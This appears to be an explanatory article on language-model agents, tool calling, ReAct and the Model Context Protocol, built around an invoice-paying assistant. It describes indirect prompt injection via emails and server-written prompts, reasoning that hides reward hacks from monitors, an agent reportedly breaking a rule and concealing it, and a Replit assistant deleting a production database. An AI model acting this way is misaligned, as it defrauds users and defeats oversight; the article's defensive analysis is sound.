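# Safety and Reliability of Tool-Use Interfaces for Language-Model Agents

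## What connects a language model to its tools?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Because it only outputs text, it cannot send an email, check a bank balance or move money on its own. Developers therefore connect it to a second program, the runtime, which finds requests written in an agreed format in the model's output, carries them out and returns the results to the model as text. A tool is a function that the model can request the runtime to run. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, requesting actions and receiving the results.

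*How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, says, "The model never runs anything on its own." Every action an agent takes therefore passes through ordinary code before it takes effect, and a programmer can inspect that code, restrict it or make it wait for a person's approval. But the request comes from a model whose output nobody can fully predict.

### An assistant that pays an invoice

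Take an assistant with access to a user's email, calendar and bank account. The user types, "Please pay the invoice Northgate Printing emailed me this week." Northgate's email carries invoice number 2291, for £480, due on 18 December. The assistant has five tools:

| Tool | Inputs | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `search_email` | query | Returns the sender, subject and identifier of each matching message |
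| `read_email` | message identifier | Returns the text of one message |
| `send_email` | recipient, subject, body | Sends a message from the user's address |
| `create_event` | title, date | Adds an entry to the user's calendar |
| `send_payment` | payee, account, amount, currency, reference | Sends money from the user's bank account |

The model learns of each tool through a definition with a name, a description in plain English, and a schema. The schema is a machine-readable list of the fields the tool accepts and the type of each. The payment tool's definition might look like this in the format of OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*. The notation is JSON, a common plain-text format for structured data.

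```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "send_payment",
  "description": "Send money from the user's bank account. Use only for a bill the user has asked to pay.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "payee": { "type": "string" },
      "account": { "type": "string", "description": "IBAN of the payee" },
      "amount": { "type": "number" },
      "currency": { "type": "string", "enum": ["GBP", "EUR", "USD"] },
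      "reference": { "type": "string", "description": "Invoice number" }
    },
    "required": ["payee", "account", "amount", "currency", "reference"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "strict": true
}
```

Software can check some of this. For example, it can reject a call that lacks an amount or gives the currency as "pounds". But it doesn't check the sentence about bills the user has asked to pay, which only the model reads.

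### One turn of the loop

The application first sends the model the user's message and the five definitions. These become part of the context, which is all the text the model reads before it writes its next output. OpenAI inserts the definitions into the system message, a block of standing instructions, in a syntax its models were trained on. The definitions take up space in the context and are billed as input. As a loose guideline, OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn, since models choose more accurately from a short list.

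The model then writes either an ordinary answer or a structured request, known as a tool call or function call. By default the choice is the model's, although a developer can require a call, name the tool or rule calls out. For the invoice, the assistant would first call `search_email` and then `read_email`. Once the text of Northgate's message is in the context, the model might write this (with the arguments laid out for easier reading):

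```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_03",
  "name": "send_payment",
  "arguments": {
    "payee": "Northgate Printing",
    "account": "GB29NWBK60161331926819",
    "amount": 480.00,
    "currency": "GBP",
    "reference": "2291"
  }
}
```

A model's tool call has no effect until the runtime acts on it. The runtime has to read the call, match the name to a real function, check the arguments and run the function. The developer decides what else happens before the function runs. Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)* documents a ready-made loop that validates types, runs each tool as soon as the model calls it, turns errors into results and keeps track of the conversation. If a person must approve certain calls, Anthropic tells developers to write the loop by hand. Some tools, including web search, run on Anthropic's own servers. A developer normally sees those calls only after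 they have run, so a check in the developer's own code comes too late to stop them.

After the payment function finishes, the runtime adds its result to the context, usually as a string such as "Payment sent", with the identifier `call_03` to show which call it answers. The application then sends the model the original messages, the model's own call and the result. The cycle repeats each time the model writes another call, and ends when the model writes a final answer, reaches a length limit or refuses to go on.

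Anthropic points out that the model never receives a tool's code, only its schema and whatever the tool returns. If the bank has held the payment for review but the function returns "Payment sent", the assistant will probably tell the user that the bill is paid. Models can also write several calls in one output, so the assistant could request the payment and a calendar entry reading "Northgate paid" together, before any result shows whether the payment went through. Developers can turn off these parallel calls.

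The pattern dates from about 2022, when *ReAct* (Yao and Cao, 2022) described a method in which a model alternates written reasoning with actions and reads the observation that each action returns. Model providers built the action half into their products the following year. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 trained to recognise when a request needed a function and to write the arguments as JSON. Willison's blog post on the launch, *OpenAI*, described the feature as in effect an implementation of ReAct. Each application still needed its own connector to each service. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which any application can discover and use the tools of any service that supports it. Three applications and three services need nine custom connectors, but only six connections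 to a shared standard (Schlapbach, 2026, *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol*). When Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) announced that MCP would move to a fund under the Linux Foundation, the competing products ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot already supported it, and more than 10,000 public servers offered tools or data through it. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of the MCP development kits. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reported that by August ChatGPT users were generating 98 times as many MCP tool calls as in January.

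### Instructions and data in one stream

The tool definitions, the user's request and the text of Northgate's email all reach the model as a single sequence of tokens. OpenAI (2025) published Harmony, the format on which it trained its gpt-oss models, and the page for the accompanying software package shows a sample prompt. The sample begins with a statement that the model is ChatGPT, followed by an instruction to answer in riddles, the definitions of two tools and a user's question about the weather in San Francisco. Special tokens mark where each message begins and ends. Tool results join the same sequence. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a model that writes the tokens of a film search, and the next tokens hold the search tool's output.

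When the assistant calls `read_email`, whatever the sender typed enters the same text as the user's own instructions. The markers record where each part came from, and training can teach a model to give the parts different weight, but neither guarantees that the model won't follow instructions in the email. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this problem with an older one in databases. Attackers used to type database commands into the fields of web forms, and careless websites ran them. Programmers can now reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which separate the command from the values so that the database never interprets a value as a command. David C argues that language models have no such separation because they only predict the next token from the text so far. Training a model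 to put instructions above data, or labelling the data as data, adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks, so he thinks the weakness may never be fully fixed. A well-trained model might still ignore a planted command nearly every time, but he argues that nothing in its construction forces it to.

Indirect prompt injection is an attack in which someone places instructions in material an agent will read, and the agent follows them against its user's wishes. In the invoice example, an attacker with no access to the assistant could email the user a message telling any assistant that reads it to send the £480 to a different account.

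OpenAI warned of this on the day it launched function calling, citing a working demonstration in which a tool's output steered a model into unintended actions. It advised developers to take information only from trusted tools and to have the user confirm steps such as sending an email or making a purchase. The first recommendation is hard to follow for an assistant that reads email, because anyone who has the address can send it text.

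### Reliability and safety

An agent is reliable if it does its task correctly and consistently, despite ordinary faults such as a slow server or an oddly worded request. It is safe if the harm it can do stays within bounds, even when someone is attacking it. An assistant that fails to find an invoice one time in ten, tells the user, and stops is unreliable but does little damage. An assistant that pays every invoice in the inbox on time and in the exact amount, including forged ones, is unsafe, but it would get full marks on a test that contained only genuine invoices.

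Engineers distinguished safety from reliability long before there were language-model agents. Leveson's *Are you sure your software will not kill anyone?* gives the example of a chemical plant that reliably produces chemicals while polluting its surroundings. Accidents can also result from how components interact, even when each one works as specified. For example, the assistant can pay a thief even though its email reader reproduces messages accurately, its model follows instructions and its payment function works.

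Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use the words a little differently. They treat safety as one of four dimensions of reliability, beside consistency, robustness and predictability, and they confine it to how much damage an agent does under natural variation and accidental faults. Deliberate attacks are outside their study. Their safety score is

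safety = 1 − P(violation) × E(severity | violation),

where the first factor is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks a constraint, and the second is the average severity of those breaches on a scale that runs up to 1. They keep this number out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would look respectable in an average. The formula has a milder case of the same trouble. An agent that commits a minor breach (severity 0.25) in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits a grave one (severity 1) in 1% of tasks. Someone deciding whether to hand over access to a bank account would want to see the two factors separately.

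### Guarantees and tendencies

A safety or reliability property can be either a guarantee or a tendency. A guarantee is a property that software enforces whatever the model writes, under stated assumptions. A tendency depends on the model's behavior, so it holds only as often as the model behaves well.

Suppose the developer of the invoice assistant adds a line to the runtime that refuses any payment above £1,000. If the model writes a call for £50,000, whether by mistake or because it followed instructions in an email, the runtime will block the payment. The block is guaranteed as long as the check has no bugs and the assistant has no other route to the account. The guarantee is narrow, because the check would still allow two payments of £900, or £480 to the wrong person.

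A good model will almost always follow the sentence in the tool's description, "Use only for a bill the user has asked to pay", but the runtime would still carry out a call that broke it. Rabanser and colleagues list an incident in which the AI assistant of Replit, a coding platform, deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it. If the runtime had withheld permission to delete, the assistant could not have deleted the database, however the model interpreted those instructions.

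Designers can often guarantee behavior that a model only tends to show by moving a decision out of the model and into code. OpenAI's `strict` setting, used in the definition above, is a small example. It makes calls reliably match the schema, which is otherwise only "best effort". The same guide advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already knows. In the invoice example, the developer would remove the `account` field and have the payment function look up Northgate's bank details in a list that the user has approved. No email could then put a new account number into the call, as long as the assistant can't edit the list. However, the assistant also couldn't pay a new supplier until the user added its details by hand.

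## What does interleaving reasoning with action change?

The invoice assistant's loop works without written reasoning because a model can go straight from a request to a tool call. Yao and Cao had the model also write notes to itself between calls. These notes change only what the model has read when it picks its next action. They add no check to the runtime, so they may make better actions more likely but can't guarantee them.

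### Thoughts as actions

At each step t, an agent receives an observation oₜ from its environment and takes an action aₜ from a set A of possible actions. Its policy, written π(aₜ | cₜ), gives the probability of each action in the context

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ).

For the invoice assistant, A is the set of calls it can make to its five tools, and oₜ is the result of the latest call. ReAct enlarges the set of actions to

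Â = A ∪ L,

where L is the set of all possible text. Yao and Cao call an action from L a thought. A thought does nothing to the environment and brings back no observation. It only lengthens the context:

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ).

Picking the right action directly from a long context can take a lot of inference. A thought lets the model write down part of that inference, such as which steps remain, and read it back as text. But the definition doesn't require the next action to agree with the thought. The assistant could write "I should check this account number with the user" and then call `send_payment`, and the runtime would send the money.

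Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, reprint parts of an episode from ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated house. The task is to put a spray bottle on the toilet. In shortened form, the episode runs like this:

| Step | Output | Type | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find a spray bottle, take it, then put it on the toilet | Thought | Longer context |
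| 2 | Cabinets 1 to 4 are likely places, so start with cabinet 1 | Thought | Longer context |
| 3 | Go to cabinet 1 | Action | The agent sees a cloth, a bar of soap and a soap bottle |
| 4 | Open cabinet 2 | Action | The agent sees a candle and a spray bottle |
| 5 | There is the spray bottle, so take it next | Thought | Longer context |
| 6 | Take the spray bottle | Action | The agent holds the bottle |
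| 7 | Go to the toilet and put the bottle on it | Two actions | The task is complete |

The game's software replies "OK" to every thought, which gives the model no new information. But the thought stays in the context, so if it listed likely places for a spray bottle and cabinet 1 has none, the model can move on to the next place. Yao and Cao describe a run without thoughts in which the model kept trying to take a pepper shaker from a sink that didn't contain one.

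### The 2022 experiments

Yao and Cao tested ReAct on Google's PaLM-540B. For the main results, they put a few worked examples in the prompt and did no further training. In each example, people had written out the thoughts, actions and results for a similar task.

Two of the four tests were about facts. HotpotQA consists of questions whose answers draw on two or more Wikipedia articles, and in FEVER the model decides whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or leaves it open. For both, the model could search for an article and get its first five sentences, look up the next sentence containing a given string, or finish with an answer. The other two tests, ALFWorld and WebShop, required the model to complete tasks. WebShop is a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products, where the model has to buy an item that fits a description.

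The baselines used the same worked examples with parts removed. One kept only the actions and their results, and another kept only the reasoning, a method known as chain of thought. The table gives the percentage of tasks each method got right. Its last row shows the specially trained systems that Yao and Cao used for comparison.

| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
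| Direct answer | 28.7 | 57.1 | – | – |
| Reasoning only | 29.4 | 56.3 | – | – |
| Actions only | 25.7 | 58.9 | 45 | 30.1 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 | 71 | 40.0 |
| Specially trained system | 67.5 | 89.5 | 37 | 29.1 |

ReAct helped most on the longer tasks. Each ALFWorld figure is the best of several trials and so overstates typical performance, but ReAct's worst trial (48%) still beat the best trial without thoughts. The content of the thoughts seemed to matter. When they were limited to the state of the house and what remained to be done, the best score fell from 71% to 53%. On WebShop, expert humans reached 59.6%, well ahead of every system.

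The gains on the factual tests were small, and on HotpotQA the model did slightly better with reasoning alone. To find out why, Yao and Cao hand-labelled 200 HotpotQA answers, 50 right and 50 wrong from both ReAct and the reasoning-only method. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the reasoning-only failures and none of ReAct's. Among the right answers, 14% of the reasoning-only ones included invented facts or reasoning, against 6% for ReAct. But reasoning errors made up 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for reasoning alone, and searches that found nothing useful accounted for another 23% of ReAct's failures.

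Those are shares of the failures, and both methods failed on more than 70% of the questions. As shares of all questions, invention sank about 40% of the reasoning-only attempts, while reasoning errors sank about 34% of ReAct's attempts and 11% of the reasoning-only ones. So looking things up removed one large source of error and roughly tripled another. (With only 50 failures labelled per method, a true invention rate of several per cent could still have shown up as zero.)

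A model with a search tool invents fewer facts because it can copy them from a retrieved article. Without search, it has to produce each fact from what it learned in training, and if it gets one wrong, its later reasoning builds on the mistake. However, retrieval only makes the model faithful to its source, and the source may be false, as a forged invoice would be.

The new errors came partly from the format. Yao and Cao think the fixed alternation of thought, action and observation left the model less free in how it reasoned. It often generated the same thought and action over and over. They suspected that their decoding method, which always picked the most probable next token, caused this repetition. That seems plausible, since a failed search adds almost nothing to the context, so the most probable continuation may be the same search.

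A runtime can cap the number of steps to guarantee that a loop of reasoning and action ends. Yao and Cao stopped ReAct after seven steps on HotpotQA and five on FEVER. If it had no answer by then, they sampled 21 reasoning-only attempts and took the most common answer. This combination scored 35.1% on HotpotQA, the best result among the prompting methods they tried.

### How much came from the examples?

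*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) argued that ReAct's success owed little to reasoning. In ALFWorld, both worked examples in the prompt were of the same task type as the problem the model had to solve. A model asked to put a soap bottle somewhere had already read two complete solutions for putting an object somewhere, and might only need to copy them with the names changed.

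They tested this by altering the examples and leaving the tasks alone. In one version they gathered all the thoughts at the start of each example. In another they swapped the useful thoughts for a placebo along the lines of "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step". In a third they used examples from a different type of task. Bhambri and colleagues, the same three researchers, later added the actions-only baseline. Their ALFWorld success rates, in per cent, were:

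| Model | Actions only | ReAct | Thoughts at the start | Placebo thoughts | Examples of another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.3 | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44 | 50.7 | 61.9 | 41 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 70.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 36.6 | 3.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 56.6 | 50 | 30 | 6.6 |

The results in the last column are the most damaging for ReAct. Every model fell below 7%, even though the task types share the same house and most of the same actions. Smaller changes also hurt performance. Replacing object names in the examples with synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 27.6% to 1.6%. When the examples showed how to place one object and the task was to place two, GPT-3.5 Instruct fell from 52% to 9%.

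Similar examples can explain why a method scores well, but not the gap between ReAct and actions alone in 2022, because both methods had the same examples. With PaLM, the thoughts themselves made a difference. Claude 3 Opus also did better with real thoughts than with placebo ones, by more than chance would easily produce on 60 tasks. With GPT-4, though, adding thoughts cut the score from 70% to 26.7%. The value of the thoughts evidently depended on the model, which the 2022 results couldn't have shown.

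Putting all the thoughts at the start also works only in some settings. Bhambri and colleagues note that they could do it because ALFWorld doesn't change while the agent is acting. The invoice assistant can't reason about whether £480 is the right amount before it has opened the email. The experiments varied where the written thoughts went and what they contained, but in every version the model still acted, read the result and acted again, so the experiments don't test the value of feedback.

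The WebShop rerun is weaker evidence. Bhambri and colleagues didn't have the exact shopping instructions used in 2022, so they drew new ones at random, and no model scored above 9% with any method. GPT-4 scored 8% with actions alone and 4% with ReAct, a difference of two purchases on 50 tasks. They read the low scores as further evidence that the earlier success came from the examples. They may be right, but when nearly every attempt fails, the test can't show much about whether thoughts help.

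### Models trained to reason between calls

Newer models rely less on copying examples to interleave reasoning with action, because developers now train them to do it. Yao and Cao saw an early sign that such training would work. When they prompted the two smaller PaLM models with examples, ReAct was the worst of four methods. After fine-tuning on 3,000 successful episodes, ReAct was the best, and the 8-billion-parameter model using it beat every prompting method on a model nearly eight times its size.

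Developers of current models mostly use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes the outputs from high-scoring attempts more likely. The model can learn from these scores when to think, call a tool or stop, without worked examples in the prompt. A survey, *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026), calls ReAct a canonical control loop for prompted tool use, and the trained models keep the same loop. Critics can still ask whether a model has learned to reason or to imitate, but they now have to compare new tasks with the training tasks, which outsiders usually can't see.

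*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report on a family of Chinese models, calls the pattern interleaved thinking. The model repeatedly produces reasoning rₜ, then an action aₜ, and receives an observation oₜ. It carries all its earlier reasoning into later turns. Keeping that reasoning follows the rule cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ) in ReAct's notation, but an application can break it by deleting old reasoning to save space. When the MiniMax developers deleted it before each new turn, results got worse, most of all in long searches and software engineering.

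Two other studies also found that keeping a model's earlier thinking in context improves results. *DeepTool* (2026) trains a model by reinforcement learning to think between calls, and keeping the earlier thinking improved results on all seven benchmarks, including a gain of 3.2% on a set of mathematics problems. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports a gain of about 2–5% on the multi-turn part of BFCL, a function-calling benchmark. A model trained with its earlier thinking in context may do badly without it simply because the context is unfamiliar, which may explain some of the effect. Either way, a developer who trims the reasoning to save tokens should expect a somewhat less reliable agent.

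Training can also produce different styles of tool use. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) compares agents that think briefly and call tools often with agents that think longer and call tools less. More than 70% of the tool calls made by the agents that thought longer succeeded, a much higher rate than for the other agents, and they also did better on the tasks overall. This fits the idea that thinking longer prevents wasted calls, though a better model might also just need fewer of them.

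For the invoice assistant, reasoning is useful between `read_email` and `send_payment`. The model may notice then that the invoice is addressed to another company, or that its total doesn't match the items listed. To check whether the account number belongs to Northgate, it needs a source other than the email, such as the user's approved list.

### Planning first, or writing a program

A ReAct agent processes much more text than it generates because the application resends the whole context, including earlier observations, at every step. Verma and colleagues used about 14 million input tokens and 150,000 output tokens on 134 household tasks, or roughly 93 input tokens for each output token.

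*ReWOO* (2023) proposed planning every step before seeing any result. *Prompt Design and Engineering* (2024) describes ReWOO's three parts. A planner writes a set of linked steps, a worker runs the tools and collects their results, and a solver writes the answer from the plan and the results.

Simple arithmetic shows the saving. Suppose the instructions and tool definitions take up P tokens, each step adds s tokens, and the task needs k tool calls. A ReAct loop calls the model k + 1 times and reads

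(k + 1)P + s·k(k + 1)/2

tokens in all. With one call to plan and one to write the answer, the total is about

2P + ks.

With P = 2,000, s = 500 and five tool calls, the loop reads 19,500 tokens and the plan-first agent reads 6,500. The gap widens as tasks get longer, because the loop's total grows with the square of the number of steps. Providers often charge less for text a model has recently read, so the difference in price can be smaller than the difference in tokens.

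The plan-first agent gives up flexibility in exchange. The assistant might plan to search for Northgate's email, read it and pay the amount it gives. If the search finds two invoices and a note cancelling one of them, the plan has no step for choosing between them. *ReWOO* found its method relatively robust when tools failed, presumably because a bad result can't change steps that the planner has already written. Carrying on after a failed search does no harm when the task is to answer a question about history, but stopping would usually be better when the task is to make a payment. A fixed plan does have some security value, since text in an email can't add steps to it.

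The other alternative is to let the model write a program. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024) presents CodeAct, a method in which each action is Python code that can call several tools, store their results and use loops and conditions. The model receives the output, including any errors, and can then write more code. Compared with actions written as text or JSON, code raised the success rate by up to 20 percentage points and took up to 30% fewer actions. It did at least as well as those formats for most of the models tested.

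Suppose the user asks how much Northgate has charged this year, and the mailbox holds 40 of its invoices. The assistant could write:

```python
total = 0
for message in search_email("Northgate invoice 2026"):
    text = read_email(message.id)
    total += find_amount(text)
print(total)
```

Here `find_amount` is a short function, also written by the model, that extracts the figure after "Amount due". Only the printed total enters the context. If each email is 600 tokens long, a ReAct loop would add 24,000 tokens of email to the model's context, and a plan-first agent would pass the same 24,000 to its solver at the end. Anthropic described a similar design for MCP in 2025, in which the model writes code that calls MCP servers' tools, and intermediate results stay out of the context unless the code prints them.

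But a model that reads fewer of the messages can miss important details. If one email says "this replaces our invoice of 3 March", the program counts both bills, and the model doesn't catch the error because it never sees that sentence. Code can handle only the exceptions its author thought of. An agent could use a program to process the 40 routine messages and print any others that don't fit the expected pattern, so that the model can read them.

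Programs also change where a developer has to put checks. With separate tool calls, the runtime can compare each request with a list of five permitted names. A program can do whatever the interpreter allows, so the runtime needs to confine the code, for instance by blocking network access. The £1,000 limit from the earlier example has to be enforced inside the payment function or at the bank, so that it applies to every payment regardless of how the program makes it.

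### Can the reasoning show why an agent acted?

Yao and Cao presented readable thoughts as a safety benefit because people could inspect them and correct an agent by editing one. This works only if the thoughts reflect what drives the agent's actions. The placebo results give some reason to doubt that they do, since two of the four models did better in ALFWorld when their examples contained useless thoughts. Verma and colleagues also found that 40% of GPT-3.5 Instruct's thoughts were immediately followed by an action the game didn't allow.

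Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reports what influenced the model. To test this, Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, added a cue to multiple-choice questions, such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D". When a model switched its answer to D, they checked whether it described the cue's effect. Reasoning models did so much more often than ordinary models, but not every time.

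Training can make this worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines a small training run, separate from any production model, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Google looked for reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task as intended. The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end.

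The model kept taking shortcuts. During the run, features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while words about hacking in its reasoning became 61% less common. If those features track the number of hacks, the number of hacks it didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning from the training process, and the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. Pressure on the reasoning is therefore the likely cause of the drop in mentions.

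*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) compares these figures with results from CoTControl, a benchmark of how well models can control what their reasoning contains. Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, scored higher than any current model. A high score means that a model could hide things from its reasoning, though not necessarily that it does.

Reasoning can still reveal things that an agent's answer conceals. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent, built from an official tutorial, that got an unexpected result from one of its tools. In its reasoning, the model recognised that a rule in its instructions applied and that it could comply by refusing, but it broke the rule and hid this from the user. The motive is harder to establish. A reader who repeated the test on Gemini 3.1 Pro argued in a reply that the instructions were partly unclear, and that in one version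 the supposed violation was a correct reading of them.

So an admission in the reasoning is worth investigating, but the absence of one is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. If the invoice assistant pays a stranger and its reasoning reads "paying the invoice as requested", the log of tool calls will reliably show where the money went, but the reason for the payment may remain unknown.

Future models may also write out less of their reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model work outside the usual sequence of reasoning steps. Reasoning done this way leaves no text for a person or a monitoring program to check, although every tool call still has to pass through the runtime.

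## How does the Model Context Protocol expose tools, resources and prompts?

So far, the invoice assistant's developer has supplied all five of its tools. With MCP, the bank can publish `send_payment` itself, and any application that supports the standard can use it. The application then relies on another party's descriptions, code and results, so both sides need to know who chooses each step and who checks it.

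### Hosts, clients and servers

An MCP host is the application the user works with, which in the example is the assistant, including the runtime. A server is a program that offers tools or data, either on the user's computer or over the internet. For each server, the host creates a client, a connector that communicates only with that server. The invoice assistant might have separate clients for a mail server, a calendar server and the bank's server.

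The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) assigns most of the complex work to the host so that servers stay easy to build. The host decides which servers to connect to, handles the user's consent, enforces security policies and combines the servers' results in the model's context. Each server should receive only the information it needs. The full conversation stays with the host, and no server should be able to see into another.

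Despite this isolation, text from different servers still mixes in the model's context. The mail server can't contact the bank's server, but the model can copy an account number from an email into a payment. It can also send private data to the bank by copying a paragraph of email into the payment's `reference` field. Only the host can inspect the call before it is sent.

Clients and servers exchange messages in JSON-RPC 2.0, a common format for asking another program to do something. A request names a method, such as `tools/call`, and includes an `id`. The response repeats the `id` and contains a result or an error.

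### Who chooses what the agent uses

Servers can offer three things, and the specification intends a different party to choose each one:

| Feature | Content | Intended chooser | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | A function the server runs | The model | `send_payment` |
| Resource | Data with its own address | The host application | The user's list of approved payees |
| Prompt | A message template | The user | A `/pay_invoice` command |

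Model Context Protocol's *Tools* describes tools as "model-controlled", so if the bank offered the list of approved payees only through a tool, the model would decide when to check it. If the model skipped the check and paid a stranger, the user would have had no part in that decision. The developer who allowed payments without the check would have been best placed to prevent the mistake.

If the bank offers the same list as a resource, the host's own code can fetch it before every payment and compare the account numbers, regardless of the model's output. A missed check is then a bug that the host's developer can find and fix. But Model Context Protocol's *Resources* (2026) also allows an application to let the model select resources, in which case the check again depends on the model selecting the list, which it may not always do.

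A prompt normally enters the conversation because the user picked it, often by typing a command. The user is responsible for starting that step, but Model Context Protocol's *Prompts* (2026) points out that the server writes the content. When the user types `/pay_invoice`, the client sends a `prompts/get` request, and the bank's server might return this:

```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "messages": [
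    {
      "role": "user",
      "content": {
        "type": "text",
        "text": "Find the newest unpaid invoice in my email and pay it."
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The `role` field labels the bank's words as the user's. If the host passes them on unchanged, the model will probably treat them like instructions from the user. A server could add "don't ask me to confirm amounts under £500", and the user might never see it unless the host displayed the text before passing it to the model.

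Hosts don't have to follow this division, since the specification lets them present all three features however they like. The standard fields of a `tools/call` message also don't record whether the user pressed a button or the model chose the call, so anyone investigating a disputed payment at the bank would need the host's logs.

### Listing and calling the payment tool

Under the specification of 28 July 2026, the client can get the list of tools from the bank's server with a single web request. The examples here leave out login credentials and routine web headers.

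```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Method: tools/list
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "method": "tools/list",
  "params": {
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": { "elicitation": {} }
    }
  }
}
```

The `_meta` block gives the protocol version and the optional features the client supports. Here the client supports elicitation, which lets a server ask the user for information. The server replies:

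```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "tools": [
      {
        "name": "send_payment",
        "description": "Send money from the user's bank account. Use only for a bill the user has asked to pay.",
        "inputSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "payee": { "type": "string" },
            "account": { "type": "string" },
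            "amount": { "type": "number" },
            "currency": { "type": "string", "enum": ["GBP", "EUR", "USD"] },
            "reference": { "type": "string" }
          },
          "required": ["payee", "account", "amount", "currency", "reference"]
        },
        "outputSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "payment_id": { "type": "string" },
            "status": { "type": "string", "enum": ["sent", "held"] }
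          },
          "required": ["payment_id", "status"]
        }
      }
    ],
    "ttlMs": 300000,
    "cacheScope": "private"
  }
}
```

The host puts this definition into the format its model expects and adds it to the context. A tool name must be unique only within its server, so if the mail and calendar servers both offered a tool named `search`, the host would need to distinguish them, for example by adding a prefix to each name.

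When the model writes a payment call, the client turns it into a second request:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: send_payment
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "send_payment",
    "arguments": {
      "payee": "Northgate Printing",
      "account": "GB29NWBK60161331926819",
      "amount": 480.00,
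      "currency": "GBP",
      "reference": "2291"
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": { "elicitation": {} }
    }
  }
}
```

Suppose the bank accepts the payment but holds it for review. It could return this result:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
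    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "{\"payment_id\": \"pay_7f3a\", \"status\": \"held\"}" }
    ],
    "structuredContent": { "payment_id": "pay_7f3a", "status": "held" },
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The `content` list holds unstructured results, which can be text, images, audio or links to resources. An email from `read_email` would arrive there as a block of text. The `structuredContent` field holds data that a program can use directly, in the form `outputSchema` describes. The host could mark the invoice as paid only when `status` is `sent`. If the tool returned only a string such as "Payment sent", the host would have to infer the status from the wording.

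To support older clients, servers should put the same data in both the text field and the structured field, but the message format doesn't require the two to match. In one of the Model Context Protocol specification's examples, the text is an English sentence about two users and the structured field is a list of their details. If a host showed the text to the model and used the structured data in its own code, a poorly written server could give the model and the code different information about the same payment. The `isError` field marks a call that the tool couldn't complete.

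### What changed in July 2026

Under the previous revision (November 2025), a client opened a connection with an `initialize` message. The server answered with a session identifier, which the client had to attach to every later request. An operator running several copies of a server had to route each client's requests to the copy that had issued its session, and the copies needed a shared store of sessions.

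The new revision removes the handshake and the session. Every request includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities, and a server must reject a request that lacks them. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) also forbids servers to infer anything from earlier requests, even on the same connection. Any copy of the bank's server can therefore answer any request. A client can send its name, but the protocol doesn't verify it, so servers shouldn't base security decisions on it.

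Akamai, a security and cloud company, lists protocol-level session hijacking among the risks that the revision reduces or eliminates, because an attacker can no longer steal a protocol session and pose as its owner. But many applications still need to store information between calls. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* argues that the revision shifts critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators.

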